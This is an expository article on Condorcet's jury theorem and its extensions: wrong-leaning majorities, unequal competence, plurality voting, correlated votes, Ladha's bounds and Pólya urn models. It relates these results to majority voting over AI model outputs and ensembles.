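# Condorcet jury theorems with correlated votes, and what they imply for majorities of AI agents

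## Majority voting and Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that settle yes/no questions by majority vote. Suppose that each voter is right more often than wrong, and that voters make mistakes independently of one another. Then the majority is right more often than a single voter, adding voters makes it more reliable, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem in 1785. He wanted to know when an assembly or tribunal that decides by majority is probably right (Owen, Grofman and Feld 1989, *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*).

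Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, credit Laplace with the first formal proof of the theorem, in 1812. Almost everyone then forgot it until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958. Political theorists took it up as an argument for democracy. More recently, engineers have begun to cite it to justify putting one question to an AI model many times, or to several models at once, and keeping the most common answer.

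### Three reviewers and one question

Three engineers read the same software and vote on whether it contains a certain security flaw. Whether the flaw exists doesn't depend on their vote. Each engineer is right 60% of the time, and they don't talk to each other.

All three reviewers are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any one of the three may be the one who errs. The majority is right in both cases, so it is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, almost five percentage points more than a single reviewer.

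A voter's competence, written p, is the probability that the voter votes for the correct alternative; here it is 0.6. Votes are independent when knowing whether some voters are right doesn't change the probability that another is. The sum above assumes independence because it multiplies the voters' separate probabilities to get the probability of each combination of votes. If the three engineers always voted alike, the majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as one engineer alone. Majority correctness means that more than half of the voters vote for the correct alternative. Its probability in a group of n voters is P<sub>n</sub>, with n odd so that ties cannot occur.

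### The formula and what follows from it

The same counting works for a group of any odd size. Let m = (n + 1)/2 be the smallest number of votes that makes a majority. Then

$$P_n = \sum_{h=m}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{n-h}$$

The factor p<sup>h</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−h</sup> is the probability that h particular voters are right and all the others are wrong. The binomial coefficient in front of it counts the ways to choose which h voters are right, and the sum runs over every possible size of a correct majority.

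Condorcet showed that when p is above 1/2 and below 1, P<sub>n</sub> rises with n and tends to 1 as n grows without limit. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives the modern statement that most later writers follow, including that P<sub>n</sub> falls towards 0 when p is below 1/2.

For voters who are right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 is right with probability of about 0.75 and the majority of 101 with probability of about 0.98. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, worked out these values along with others for voters who are barely better than a coin:

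| Competence | 1 voter | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.926 | 0.979 | almost 1 |
| p = 0.51 | 0.510 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 | 0.737 |

To see why reliability rises, add two voters to a group of n. The newcomers can change the result only if the first n voters stood one vote apart. Either the correct side was one vote short and both newcomers are right, which rescues the decision, or the correct side was one vote ahead and both newcomers are wrong, which spoils it. Subtracting the probability of spoiling from the probability of rescuing gives the gain:

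$$P_{n+2} - P_n = (2p-1)\binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m}$$

Every factor except 2p − 1 is positive, so adding voters helps when p is above 1/2 and hurts when p is below 1/2. For p = 0.6, going from one voter to three raises the probability of a correct majority by 0.048, as in the example of the engineers. Going from three to five adds about 0.035, and the gains keep shrinking.

When p is above one half, the majority's probability of being correct approaches 1 as the group grows because of the law of large numbers: over many independent trials, the share that turn out a certain way settles near the probability of that outcome. List and Goodin illustrate this with a fair coin. A hundred tosses might give 60 heads, and a thousand might give 530. The surplus of heads over the expected number grows from 10 to 30, but it shrinks from 10% to 3% of all tosses. Votes behave like tosses of a coin biased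 towards the correct answer. If each voter has p = 0.6, the share of correct votes settles near 60%, and the majority is wrong only if that share falls below 50%. The share's typical deviation (the standard deviation) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 15 percentage points for 11 voters and about 5 for 101. A ten-point shortfall is therefore common with 11 voters but rare with 101.

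The group size needed for a given majority accuracy depends heavily on how far each voter's probability of being right, p, exceeds 0.5. As a rule of thumb, a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many voters. Grofman and colleagues note that with p = 0.8, 13 voters already take the majority's accuracy past 0.99. With p = 0.51, a thousand voters don't bring it to 0.75, but Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that 100,000 would bring it to about 0.99999999987. A hundred thousand people who are each hardly better than chance don't come that close to infallibility, and Dietrich and Spiekermann take the figure as a reason to doubt the theorem's premises.

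The formula gives how often a group's majority is right over many questions. The margin of a particular vote also shows how likely that majority is to be right. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider 14 advisers with p = 0.7, whose majority is right with probability 0.938 overall. If they split 8 to 6, the probability that the eight are right is 0.845, the same as for a 2 to 0 vote, because only the margin matters. The paper also shows that splits are normal in accurate groups. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time.

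### What the theorem takes for granted

Some of the theorem's premises don't appear in its formula. One is that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the group decides. Judgments of taste may have no such answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) also points to ambiguous questions. In a presidential election, for example, it is unclear whether voters are judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, so it is unclear what a correct vote would be.

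The theorem assumes that all voters have the same competence and that it exceeds 1/2, but real voters differ. This matters less in a large group, since Owen and colleagues proved that the probability of a correct majority still tends to 1 if average competence stays above 1/2. In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when average competence is above 1/2. If one voter is always right and two are each right 28% of the time, their average competence is 0.52, but their majority is right with probability 0.48. Adding voters can also hurt when competence differs. If two reviewers of competence 0.55 join one of competence 0.9 and the majority decides, the probability of a correct decision drops from 0.9 to about 0.75. Voters' average competence may also fall below 1/2, for instance on a trick question, and then a vote can be less likely to give the right answer than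 a single voter.

Independence fails easily, even with a secret ballot, because voters who never influence each other may still have read the same misleading report.

People tend to overlook the premise that voters are sincere, meaning that each votes for the answer he or she believes. Even voters whose only aim is a correct decision can have a reason to vote otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes that the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. But in that case four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, which makes innocence more likely than she had supposed, so she votes to acquit. If all nine reason this way, they acquit a defendant they all believe is guilty. This reasoning assumes that the others vote sincerely, so it fails when everyone follows it. Dietrich and Spiekermann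 also offer a more practical reply, that in a big group the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight preference for voting honestly outweighs the strategic motive.

### Why the theorem comes up for AI

Grofman and colleagues remarked in 1983 that their results could be carried over to artificial intelligence by relabelling the variables. By 1990 researchers were doing something close to this, modelling groups of neural networks as voters. Their work fed into the ensemble methods of machine learning, in which many programs judge the same case and a vote combines their judgments. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) traces this history and lists later medical uses, including the detection of colon cancer in tissue images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviours that an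 attacker can plant in an AI model, cites the theorem as grounds for expecting that, with enough detectors, a pooled verdict will catch these trojans with a probability approaching one.

Voting is especially easy with large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents. A model usually picks each next word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) turned this into a method. The model works through a problem step by step many times, and the most common answer becomes the final one. The idea is that faulty lines of reasoning are less likely than sound ones to reach the same answer. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, Google's model PaLM solved 56.5% with a single attempt and 74.4% with a vote over 40 attempts, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide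 to Agentic AI* (2026).

The guide gives Condorcet's explanation: if the model is right with probability p above 1/2, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, by the law of large numbers. Here p must be the model's chance of being right on the particular question, a condition that matters a good deal. The formula also determines how many samples are needed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) estimates that a model that answers correctly 60% of the time needs about 40 samples before the majority is right 90% of the time, which is consistent with the columns for 11 and 51 voters in the table above.

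Condorcet's original theorem covers only questions with two possible answers, but most questions put to a language model have more. List and Goodin extended it to plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins even if it gets less than half of them. If each independent voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, the correct answer becomes almost certain to win as the group grows. With five options, a 35% chance of choosing the correct one, and chances of 20%, 15%, 15% and 15% for the others, the correct answer wins outright with probability 0.506 among 11 voters and 0.974 among 101. So voting may still help a model that is usually wrong, provided its wrong answers are spread over several options. If the model chooses one wrong answer more often than the correct one, a large enough group will almost certainly choose a wrong answer too.

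Besides sampling one model repeatedly, developers set up panels of models to judge another model's answers, and users do something similar when they put a medical question to three chatbots. The reasons for thinking the votes are independent differ from case to case, and most writers who invoke the theorem admit that independence is doubtful. *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025) names competence and independence as the two conditions for a useful vote and warns that models with the same architecture, fine-tuned on the same data, often converge on similar answers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes independence as an idealization, because models acquire common biases from overlapping training data.

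A small example suggests how much accuracy a majority can lose when votes are correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses three classifiers to sort speakers at city council meetings, all running on the same underlying model with different inputs. Individually, they are right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. Their majority is right 87.7% of the time, which the paper presents as consistent with Condorcet's theorem under weak positive correlation. If the classifiers were independent, their majority would be right about 94.3% of the time. Voting improved on the best classifier by one percentage point instead of nearly eight, so the correlation may be stronger than the paper suggests.

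A majority of AI models can thus go wrong in two ways that the classical theorem excludes by assumption. Each model may be more likely to be wrong than right, or their errors may be correlated.

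## What voting does when the voters lean wrong

Suppose the flaw in the software tends to fool people, so that each of the three engineers is right only 40% of the time. The majority is then right with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. Asking three engineers instead of one lowers the probability of a correct decision by 0.048, which equals the increase when each was right 60% of the time.

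The match holds for every group size. With two answers and an odd number of voters, one answer or the other must win. If every voter is right with probability 0.4, the wrong answer is in the same position as the correct answer would be among voters who are right with probability 0.6. Its chance of winning is therefore the same, and the correct answer gets what is left: majority correctness at competence p is 1 minus majority correctness at competence 1 − p. The values that List and Goodin computed for competent voters turn over accordingly:

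| Competence | 1 voter | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.021 | almost 0 |
| p = 0.49 | 0.490 | 0.473 | 0.443 | 0.420 | 0.263 |

Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, call this the sting in the theorem's tail and note that it has long made democratic theorists wary of basing a case for democracy on the theorem.

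By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near p as the group grows. The majority in a large group is therefore almost certainly right if p is above 1/2 and almost certainly wrong if p is below 1/2. With p = 0.4, the share settles ten points below the 50% that a majority needs, and chance is less likely to close that gap in a larger group. At p = 1/2 there is no gap, and the majority is correct with probability 1/2 for every odd group size.

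When a group leans wrong, a larger margin makes the majority less likely to be right. The odds that the majority is right are still p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin, but p/(1 − p) is now below 1. If eleven voters with p = 0.4 split 6 to 5, the six are right with probability 0.4. If all eleven agree, they are right with probability about 0.01.

Someone who knows nothing about a yes/no question can guess and be right half the time, so ignorance by itself pulls competence down to 1/2. Competence falls below 1/2 only when something favours the wrong answer, such as a false report or a tempting fallacy. Goodin and Estlund mention the guessing argument, but they also point out that voters who all take their cue from the same misleading source could do systematically worse than chance. The political scientist Miller (1994) similarly writes that competence above 1/2 presupposes that nothing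 in the voters' surroundings systematically misleads them.

### Voters of unequal competence

Owen and colleagues proved that, as a group of voters with unequal competence grows, an average competence above 1/2 takes the probability of a correct majority to 1. Likewise, an average below 1/2 takes it to 0, so a minority of experts may not be enough to give a large group a correct majority. For example, if 201 of 1,001 voters are always right and the other 800 are right 35% of the time, the average competence is about 0.48 and the majority is right only about 7% of the time.

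A small group whose average competence is below one half can still have a majority that is right more often than not. Owen and colleagues give the example of five voters with competences 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, which average 0.48. Two of the voters are always wrong, so the majority is right only when the other three are all right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. If all five voters had competence 0.48, the majority would be right with probability about 0.463.

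The unequal group does better because it never casts more correct votes than the three it needs for a majority. On average, it casts 2.4 correct votes out of five. When it gets the answer right, the vote is always 3 to 2, but when it gets the answer wrong, the vote can be 3 to 2, 4 to 1 or 5 to 0. It can therefore be right more than half the time even though fewer than half of its votes are correct.

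Such exceptions are possible only when average competence is close to 1/2. Owen and colleagues worked out which distribution of competence makes a majority most likely to be right for a given average. When the average is just below 1/2, the best distribution is the one in the example, where a bare minority is always wrong and the remaining voters are equally competent. For three voters, this can lift the majority above 1/2 only if the average exceeds 0.471. By the same formula, the average must exceed about 0.486 for 11 voters and 0.498 for 101. When the average is further below 1/2, equal competence among all voters is best. Even then, a majority of 101 voters who average 0.48 has at most about a 0.34 chance of being right. By symmetry, in a group of any odd size from three up, an average above 0.529 guarantees that the majority is right more often than wrong.

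When average competence is exactly 1/2, the majority's accuracy depends on how competence is distributed among the voters. If every voter is right half the time, so is the majority. Suppose instead that 50 of 101 voters are always wrong and the other 51 are each right about 99% of the time. The average is still 1/2, but the majority is right only if all 51 are, which happens with probability about 0.605. If 50 voters are always right and the other 51 are each right about 1% of the time, the average is again 1/2, and the majority is right if at least one of the 51 is, which happens with probability about 0.395. As the group grows, these two extremes approach e<sup>−1/2</sup>, about 0.61, and 1 − e<sup>−1/2</sup>, about 0.39. Owen and colleagues remark that the spread persists as the group grows, so even a huge group with average competence 1/2 can have a majority accuracy anywhere between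 the two.

### Questions with more than two answers

Under plurality voting, whether a group leans wrong depends on how its wrong votes divide as well as on how many there are. Suppose that each voter picks the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3. Voters are wrong 60% of the time, but no wrong answer is as popular as the correct one. List and Goodin calculated that the correct answer comes out alone in first place with probability 0.419 among 11 voters and 0.726 among 71. Now keep the competence at 0.4 and let the mistakes gather: one tempting wrong answer attracts each voter with probability 0.5, and the other with probability 0.1. The same method gives a correct result less and less often as voters join:

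| Chances of choosing the correct answer and the two wrong ones | 11 voters | 31 voters | 51 voters | 71 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 (wrong votes scatter) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 (wrong votes gather) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

An individual voter is equally reliable in both rows.

Scattering the wrong votes also helps voters who are right slightly more than half the time. List and Goodin found that 51 voters with competence 0.51 reach the correct answer with probability 0.557 if there are only two answers. If there are three, and each voter chooses the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.25 and 0.24, the probability rises to 0.972, because the leading wrong answer gets about a quarter of the votes on average instead of nearly half.

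When there are k answers, the threshold of 1/2 can be replaced with 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing, only if the errors spread evenly across the wrong answers, as Goodin and Estlund show. Suppose there are four answers, and the correct one attracts 30% of voters, a wrong one 40% and the other two 15% each. The voters do better than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time, but a large group of them will still choose the wrong answer.

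The useful comparison is between the correct answer and its strongest rival. Goodin and Estlund give an example in which one answer gets 12% of the votes and each of the others gets 8%. If the least popular answers drop out one at a time and their supporters divide among the remaining answers in the same proportions, the last two answers finish at 60 to 40. A voter with a competence of 0.12 is therefore as good, in effect, as one who is right 60% of the time on a yes/no question. By the same calculation, the case of 0.4 against 0.5 is equivalent to a yes/no question on which voters are right about 44% of the time.

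When voters lean toward a wrong answer, a more sophisticated counting method helps very little. List and Goodin compared plurality voting with four methods that use each voter's full ranking of the answers, such as the Borda count, which gives points for every place in the ranking. They generated the rankings from the same probabilities, so an answer likely to come first was also likely to come second. With 51 voters who each have a 0.4 chance of choosing the correct answer and a 0.3 chance of choosing each of two wrong ones, the Borda count finds the correct answer with probability 0.760, compared with 0.666 for plurality. But when the chances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the correct answer is the one with 0.3, it wins with probability of no more than 0.008 among 51 voters under any of the five methods. Full rankings give more information about the voters' beliefs, which is little help when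 those beliefs favor a wrong answer.

Both patterns appear in real answers. Miller reviewed 127 multiple-choice tests he had given to undergraduates over about twenty years. For each test he filled in an extra answer sheet, marking the answer that most students had chosen on each question. The students averaged 61.7%, and the extra sheets averaged 86.6%. The extra sheet scored higher than the class average on every test, but usually lower than the best student, whose score averaged 92.1%.

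On some questions, however, one appealing wrong option drew far more than its share of the wrong answers, and the same clustering came back when Miller reused a question in another semester. Where such an option is more popular than the correct one, a bigger class would choose it more reliably. Overall scores don't show this, since a group can be right on most problems and lean wrong on a few. AI models from different developers may also settle on the same wrong answer.

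### Which side of one half?

By Condorcet's theorem, a group should trust its majority if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and distrust it if each is more likely to be wrong. But the group can't tell from its votes alone which case it is in. Suppose that 100 people vote independently between A and B, and 60 choose A. If A is correct and everyone's competence is 0.6, a particular pattern of 60 votes for A and 40 for B has probability 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰. If B is correct and everyone's competence is 0.4, each person still votes for A with probability 0.6, so the pattern has the same probability. More votes in the same proportions would not help the group distinguish the two cases.

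Goodin and Estlund argue that when a large vote splits 60 to 40, competence must be close to either 0.60 or 0.40, and that choosing between two definite numbers is easier than asking in general whether people are better than chance. Someone who presumes that fellow voters are usually right, unless there is a special reason to think otherwise, will find it hard to believe that they are right only 30% of the time, and so can trust a vote of 70 to 30. After a vote of 50.1 to 49.9, competences of 0.501 and 0.499 are about equally believable, so the presumption doesn't help.

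This explains why a landslide seems more convincing than a narrow win. The classical theorem does not, because in a very large electorate that leans toward the correct answer, even a 51% majority is almost certain to be correct. But the explanation depends on the reader's charitable assumption about the voters, which Goodin and Estlund accept can be unwarranted. If a racially charged measure passes with 90% of the vote in an electorate that is 90% white, the more likely explanation is that people voted along racial lines.

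Goodin and Estlund also discuss the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964, which opened the way to full-scale American war in Vietnam and which only two senators opposed. It is hard to believe that senators are nearly always right, or nearly always wrong, on such a question. They conclude that the senators relied on the same false account from President Johnson instead of judging independently.

That last case also shows how much the reversed theorem depends on independence. If 101 voters with competence 0.4 all copy one of them, their majority is right 40% of the time, compared with 2% if they vote independently. Dependence can therefore reduce the harm of voting when a group leans wrong, as well as the benefit when it leans right. The near-certain error in the table above, like the near-certain success in Condorcet's original result, relies on the idealized assumption that votes are independent.

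### Could one simply do the opposite?

Someone who is wrong on 60% of yes/no questions is a useful adviser if one does the opposite of what they recommend. If 101 such people vote independently, the answer the majority rejects is correct about 98% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, with independent voters, the best rule for a yes/no decision weights each vote by the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's probability of being right. The weight is about 0.41 for p = 0.6, zero for p = 0.5 and about −0.41 for p = 0.4. A negative weight counts a vote for one answer as a vote for the other.

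To decide whether to reverse a majority's verdict, one has to know which way the voters lean. With 101 voters whose competence is 0.6, reversal cuts the chance of a correct decision from 98% to 2%. If competences of 0.6 and 0.4 seem equally likely, following the majority and reversing it both succeed half the time, so the vote is no better than a coin toss. Someone who is 90% sure that the competence is 0.6 rather than 0.4 can expect the majority to be right about 88% of the time, and adding voters cannot raise that above 90%.

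The votes can't reveal which way the voters lean, so that knowledge has to come from outside, most obviously from earlier questions whose answers are now known. A slight lean takes a long record to detect. Checking whether more than half of a voter's past answers were correct is a kind of majority vote, in which each answer counts once. For a voter with competence 0.49, a record of 1,001 independent answers will be more than half correct about 26% of the time, and the voter will wrongly appear to have competence above one half.

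The record must also come from questions of the same kind. Goodin and Estlund note that if voters judge the facts independently, the different margins in different elections imply that their competence varies by subject. Voters who are reliably wrong about one kind of question may be reliably right about another, and reversing their vote there would usually give the wrong answer. Voters who discovered that they leaned wrong on some kind of question could also correct themselves, so the wrong leans that last are likely to be ones that nobody has noticed and nobody knows to reverse.

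With more than two answers, knowing that the group leans wrong rules out the winner but doesn't identify which of the losing answers is correct. Goodin and Estlund point out that if a four-way vote divides 40, 30, 15 and 15, the correct answer could be any of the last three, and competence could be 30% or 15%.

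## Correlated votes and Ladha's bounds

Most groups fall somewhere between the independent voters of Condorcet's theorem and voters who all copy one person.

The correlation of votes, written ρ (rho), measures how strongly two voters tend to be right on the same occasions. It is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together. If two voters both have competence p, the probability that both are right is p² + ρp(1 − p). Suppose two of the engineers are each right 60% of the time and ρ = 0.25. Both are then right with probability 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42, compared with 0.36 for independent engineers, and both are wrong with probability 0.22 instead of 0.16. Learning that one is right raises the probability that the other is right from 0.6 to 0.7, and learning that one is wrong lowers it to 0.45. Shared evidence, similar training and mutual influence can all produce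 such a correlation, and the same formula applies whatever the cause.

### What correlation does to a large group

A majority's accuracy depends on how far the share of correct votes strays from its average, p. Count a correct vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0. One vote then has variance p(1 − p), and two votes have covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of a sum equals the n separate variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the number of correct votes has variance np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share:

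$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{share of correct votes}) = \frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

With ρ = 0 this is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks to nothing as the group grows. With a fixed positive ρ it shrinks only to p(1 − p)ρ, however many people vote. Mistakes peculiar to one voter cancel out, but mistakes that the voters have in common don't. For voters who are right 60% of the time, the share's standard deviation, in percentage points, is:

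| Correlation of votes | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | Unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 14.8 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| ρ = 0.05 | 18.1 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 25.6 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 21.9 |

If 1,001 independent voters are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is wrong only when the share of correct votes falls at least ten points below its mean, a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. With a correlation of ρ = 0.05 between votes, the same shortfall is less than one standard deviation, and adding more voters barely changes that.

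Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent votes would have the same variance as the correlated votes actually cast. Setting p(1 − p)/n<sub>eff</sub> equal to the variance above gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For positive ρ, the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, eleven votes are equivalent to about 3.7 independent ones, 101 votes to about 4.8, and no number of votes to more than 5. With ρ = 0.05, the limit is 20. If some pairs of voters are more strongly correlated than others but all voters are equally competent, ρ in both formulas is the average over all pairs. The effective number matches only the variance of the share, so it gives only a rough idea of how often the majority is right.

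Negative correlation, where voters tend to err on different occasions, helps the majority because the share of correct votes varies less than it would with independent votes. But ρ can't fall below −1/(n − 1), because the variance of that share can't be negative. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the simplest case, in which one juror is right exactly when a second is wrong, so a third can't be the opposite of both.

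### Ladha's bound

Krishna Ladha asked in 1992 how correlated votes can be before a group's majority stops being better than its average member. The result in his paper, *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, depends only on the voters' competences and their pairwise correlations. It rests on the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. Under this inequality, a quantity with variance σ² falls d or more below its average with probability at most σ²/(σ² + d²).

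Here the quantity is the number of correct votes. Its average is np, and the majority fails only if it falls below n/2, which is a shortfall of at least d = n(p − 1/2). Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate Ladha's theorem in this form, with σ² standing for the variance of the number of correct votes:

$$P_n \ge \frac{d^2}{\sigma^2+d^2}$$

The majority is sure to do at least as well as one voter if the right-hand side is at least p. Substituting n(p − 1/2) for d and np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] for σ², and solving for ρ, gives the bound:

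$$\rho \le \frac{n\left(\frac{p-1/2}{p}\right)^2-1}{n-1}$$

As the group grows, the right-hand side rises towards ((p − 1/2)/p)². The bound takes these values:

| Competence | 11 voters | 101 voters | Unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | −0.069 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| p = 0.7 | −0.010 | 0.072 | 0.082 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.055 | 0.132 | 0.141 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.117 | 0.190 | 0.198 |

These are small correlations. Two independent voters with p = 0.6 are both right 36% of the time, and the limiting bound of 0.028 lets that rise only to 36.7%. The bound stays at or below 0.25 even for voters who are almost always right.

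The negative entries arise because Chebyshev's inequality is crude. It holds for any distribution with the given average and variance, so it has to allow for the worst one. Eleven independent voters with p = 0.6 reach a correct majority with probability 0.753, but the inequality guarantees only 0.314. For 101 voters the figures are 0.979 and 0.808. At p = 0.6 Ladha's bound is negative for any group smaller than 36, so it can't confirm that a small independent group beats one of its members, although Condorcet's theorem proves that it does.

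Arrhenius and Markström also try to illustrate how loose the inequality is with a group in which exactly a bare majority is right on every question, with the correct voters chosen at random each time. The group is never wrong, yet they write that the guaranteed probability falls to 0 as the group grows. That can't be correct, because the number of correct votes is always the same, so its variance is 0 and the inequality guarantees a probability of 1. If three of five voters are right each time, for example, every voter has p = 0.6 and ρ is −0.25, the lowest possible value for a group of five.

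### Better than one member, or certain in the limit

Ladha's bound ensures that the majority is at least as reliable as one voter, but not that it approaches certainty as the group grows. For voters with p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, which is below the limiting bound of 0.141, the guaranteed probability of a correct majority rises only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.016), or about 0.85, in the limit of a large group.

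The guarantee approaches 1 only if the average correlation falls towards zero as voters join. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves more generally that a suitable voting rule becomes almost certain to find the correct answer as the group grows, if the voters are competent enough and the average covariance between them tends to zero. His theorem includes Ladha's result for large groups as a special case and covers plurality voting and the Borda count as well as majority rule.

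Whether the average correlation vanishes depends on how the group grows. Suppose 1,000 voters live in 100 households of ten, each household always votes as a block, and different households vote independently. The average correlation is about 0.009, and the effective number of votes is exactly 100. If more households join, the average correlation keeps falling and the effective number keeps rising. If the 1,000 voters instead belong to five blocks of 200, the average correlation is about 0.2 and the effective number is 5. Enlarging the five blocks equally leaves the effective number at 5, so with p = 0.6 the majority is right 68% of the time at any size. Pivato finds that voters who influence one another through a social network still meet his condition if the network isn't too densely connected, and that discussion does no harm if nobody is too influential.

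A vanishing average covariance is sufficient but not necessary for certainty. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, show this by mixing two kinds of voter. If 51 of 101 voters are always right and the other 50 all copy one coin toss, the average covariance is about 0.06 and stays near that level as the group grows in the same proportions. The majority is still always right because the reliable voters outnumber the rest.

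Peleg and Zamir also prove that a group can't approach certainty as it grows if its average competence stays below 1/2 plus the variance that remains in the share of correct votes. For equally competent voters with p = 0.6, the remaining variance is 0.24ρ, so the group can't approach certainty if ρ stays above about 0.42, however the correlation is distributed among the voters.

### Votes that share a hidden competence

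Competence and average correlation do not fully determine how a group votes. Ladha's second paper, published in 1993, gets stronger results by assuming that the votes are exchangeable, which means that the probability of a pattern of votes depends on how many voters are right but not on which ones. Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that if the group could be extended without limit, exchangeable votes behave as if one competence q were drawn at random for everybody and the voters then voted independently with that competence. Pivato suggests reading q as the effect of a common source of information.

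The value q is the voters' problem-specific competence, their probability of being right on the particular question, and p is its average over questions. Two voters are both right with probability equal to the average of q², which is p² plus the variance of q. Comparing this with the formula p² + ρp(1 − p) shows that

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)}$$

Correlation between exchangeable voters therefore measures how much their competence varies from question to question. On each question, the share of correct votes in a large group settles near q, not near p. As the group grows without limit, the majority is right if q is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below, so its accuracy approaches the probability that q exceeds 1/2, plus half the probability that q is exactly 1/2. If q is 0.55 on half of all questions and 0.65 on the other half, p is 0.6 and ρ is about 0.01, but the majority's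 accuracy still approaches 1 because q is always above 1/2.

The statistician Sven Berg, in 1993, and Ladha, in a third paper in 1995, derived results for particular distributions of votes. Ladha considered normal, hypergeometric and Pólya models. The last two describe voting as drawing balls from an urn, where a white ball is a correct vote and a black ball a wrong one.

In the hypergeometric model, each voter draws a ball from an urn and keeps it, and a white ball means a correct vote. Each correct vote leaves fewer white balls for the next voter, so the votes are negatively correlated. If the urn holds six white balls and four black ones and ten people vote, exactly six are right. Pivato reports that Berg and Ladha showed Condorcet's limit result still holds in this model, so the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the number of voters grows.

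In the Pólya model, each voter returns the ball she drew along with another of the same colour, so every vote makes the next voter more likely to vote the same way. If the urn starts with two white balls and one black one, the first voter is right with probability 2/3. If she is right, the urn then holds three white balls out of four, and the next voter is right with probability 3/4. If she is wrong, the next voter is right with probability 1/2. Both are right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, which is 1/18 more than the 4/9 expected of independent voters. Dividing 1/18 by p(1 − p) = 2/9 gives a correlation of ρ = 1/4. Later voters also have an overall competence of 2/3, and every pair of voters has the same correlation.

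The votes in this model are exchangeable, and the hidden competence q follows a Beta(2,1) distribution, with density 2q. The probability that q lies below 1/2 is (1/2)² = 0.25, so the probability that the majority is right approaches 0.75 as the number of voters grows. If the urn starts with one white ball and two black ones, p is 1/3, the density is 2(1 − q), and the limit is 0.25.

| Probability that the majority is right | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | Unlimited voters |
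|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2/3, independent | 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.878 | above 0.999 | 1 |
| p = 2/3, Pólya with ρ = 1/4 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.731 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| p = 1/3, independent | 0.333 | 0.259 | 0.122 | below 0.001 | 0 |
| p = 1/3, Pólya with ρ = 1/4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.269 | 0.252 | 0.250 |

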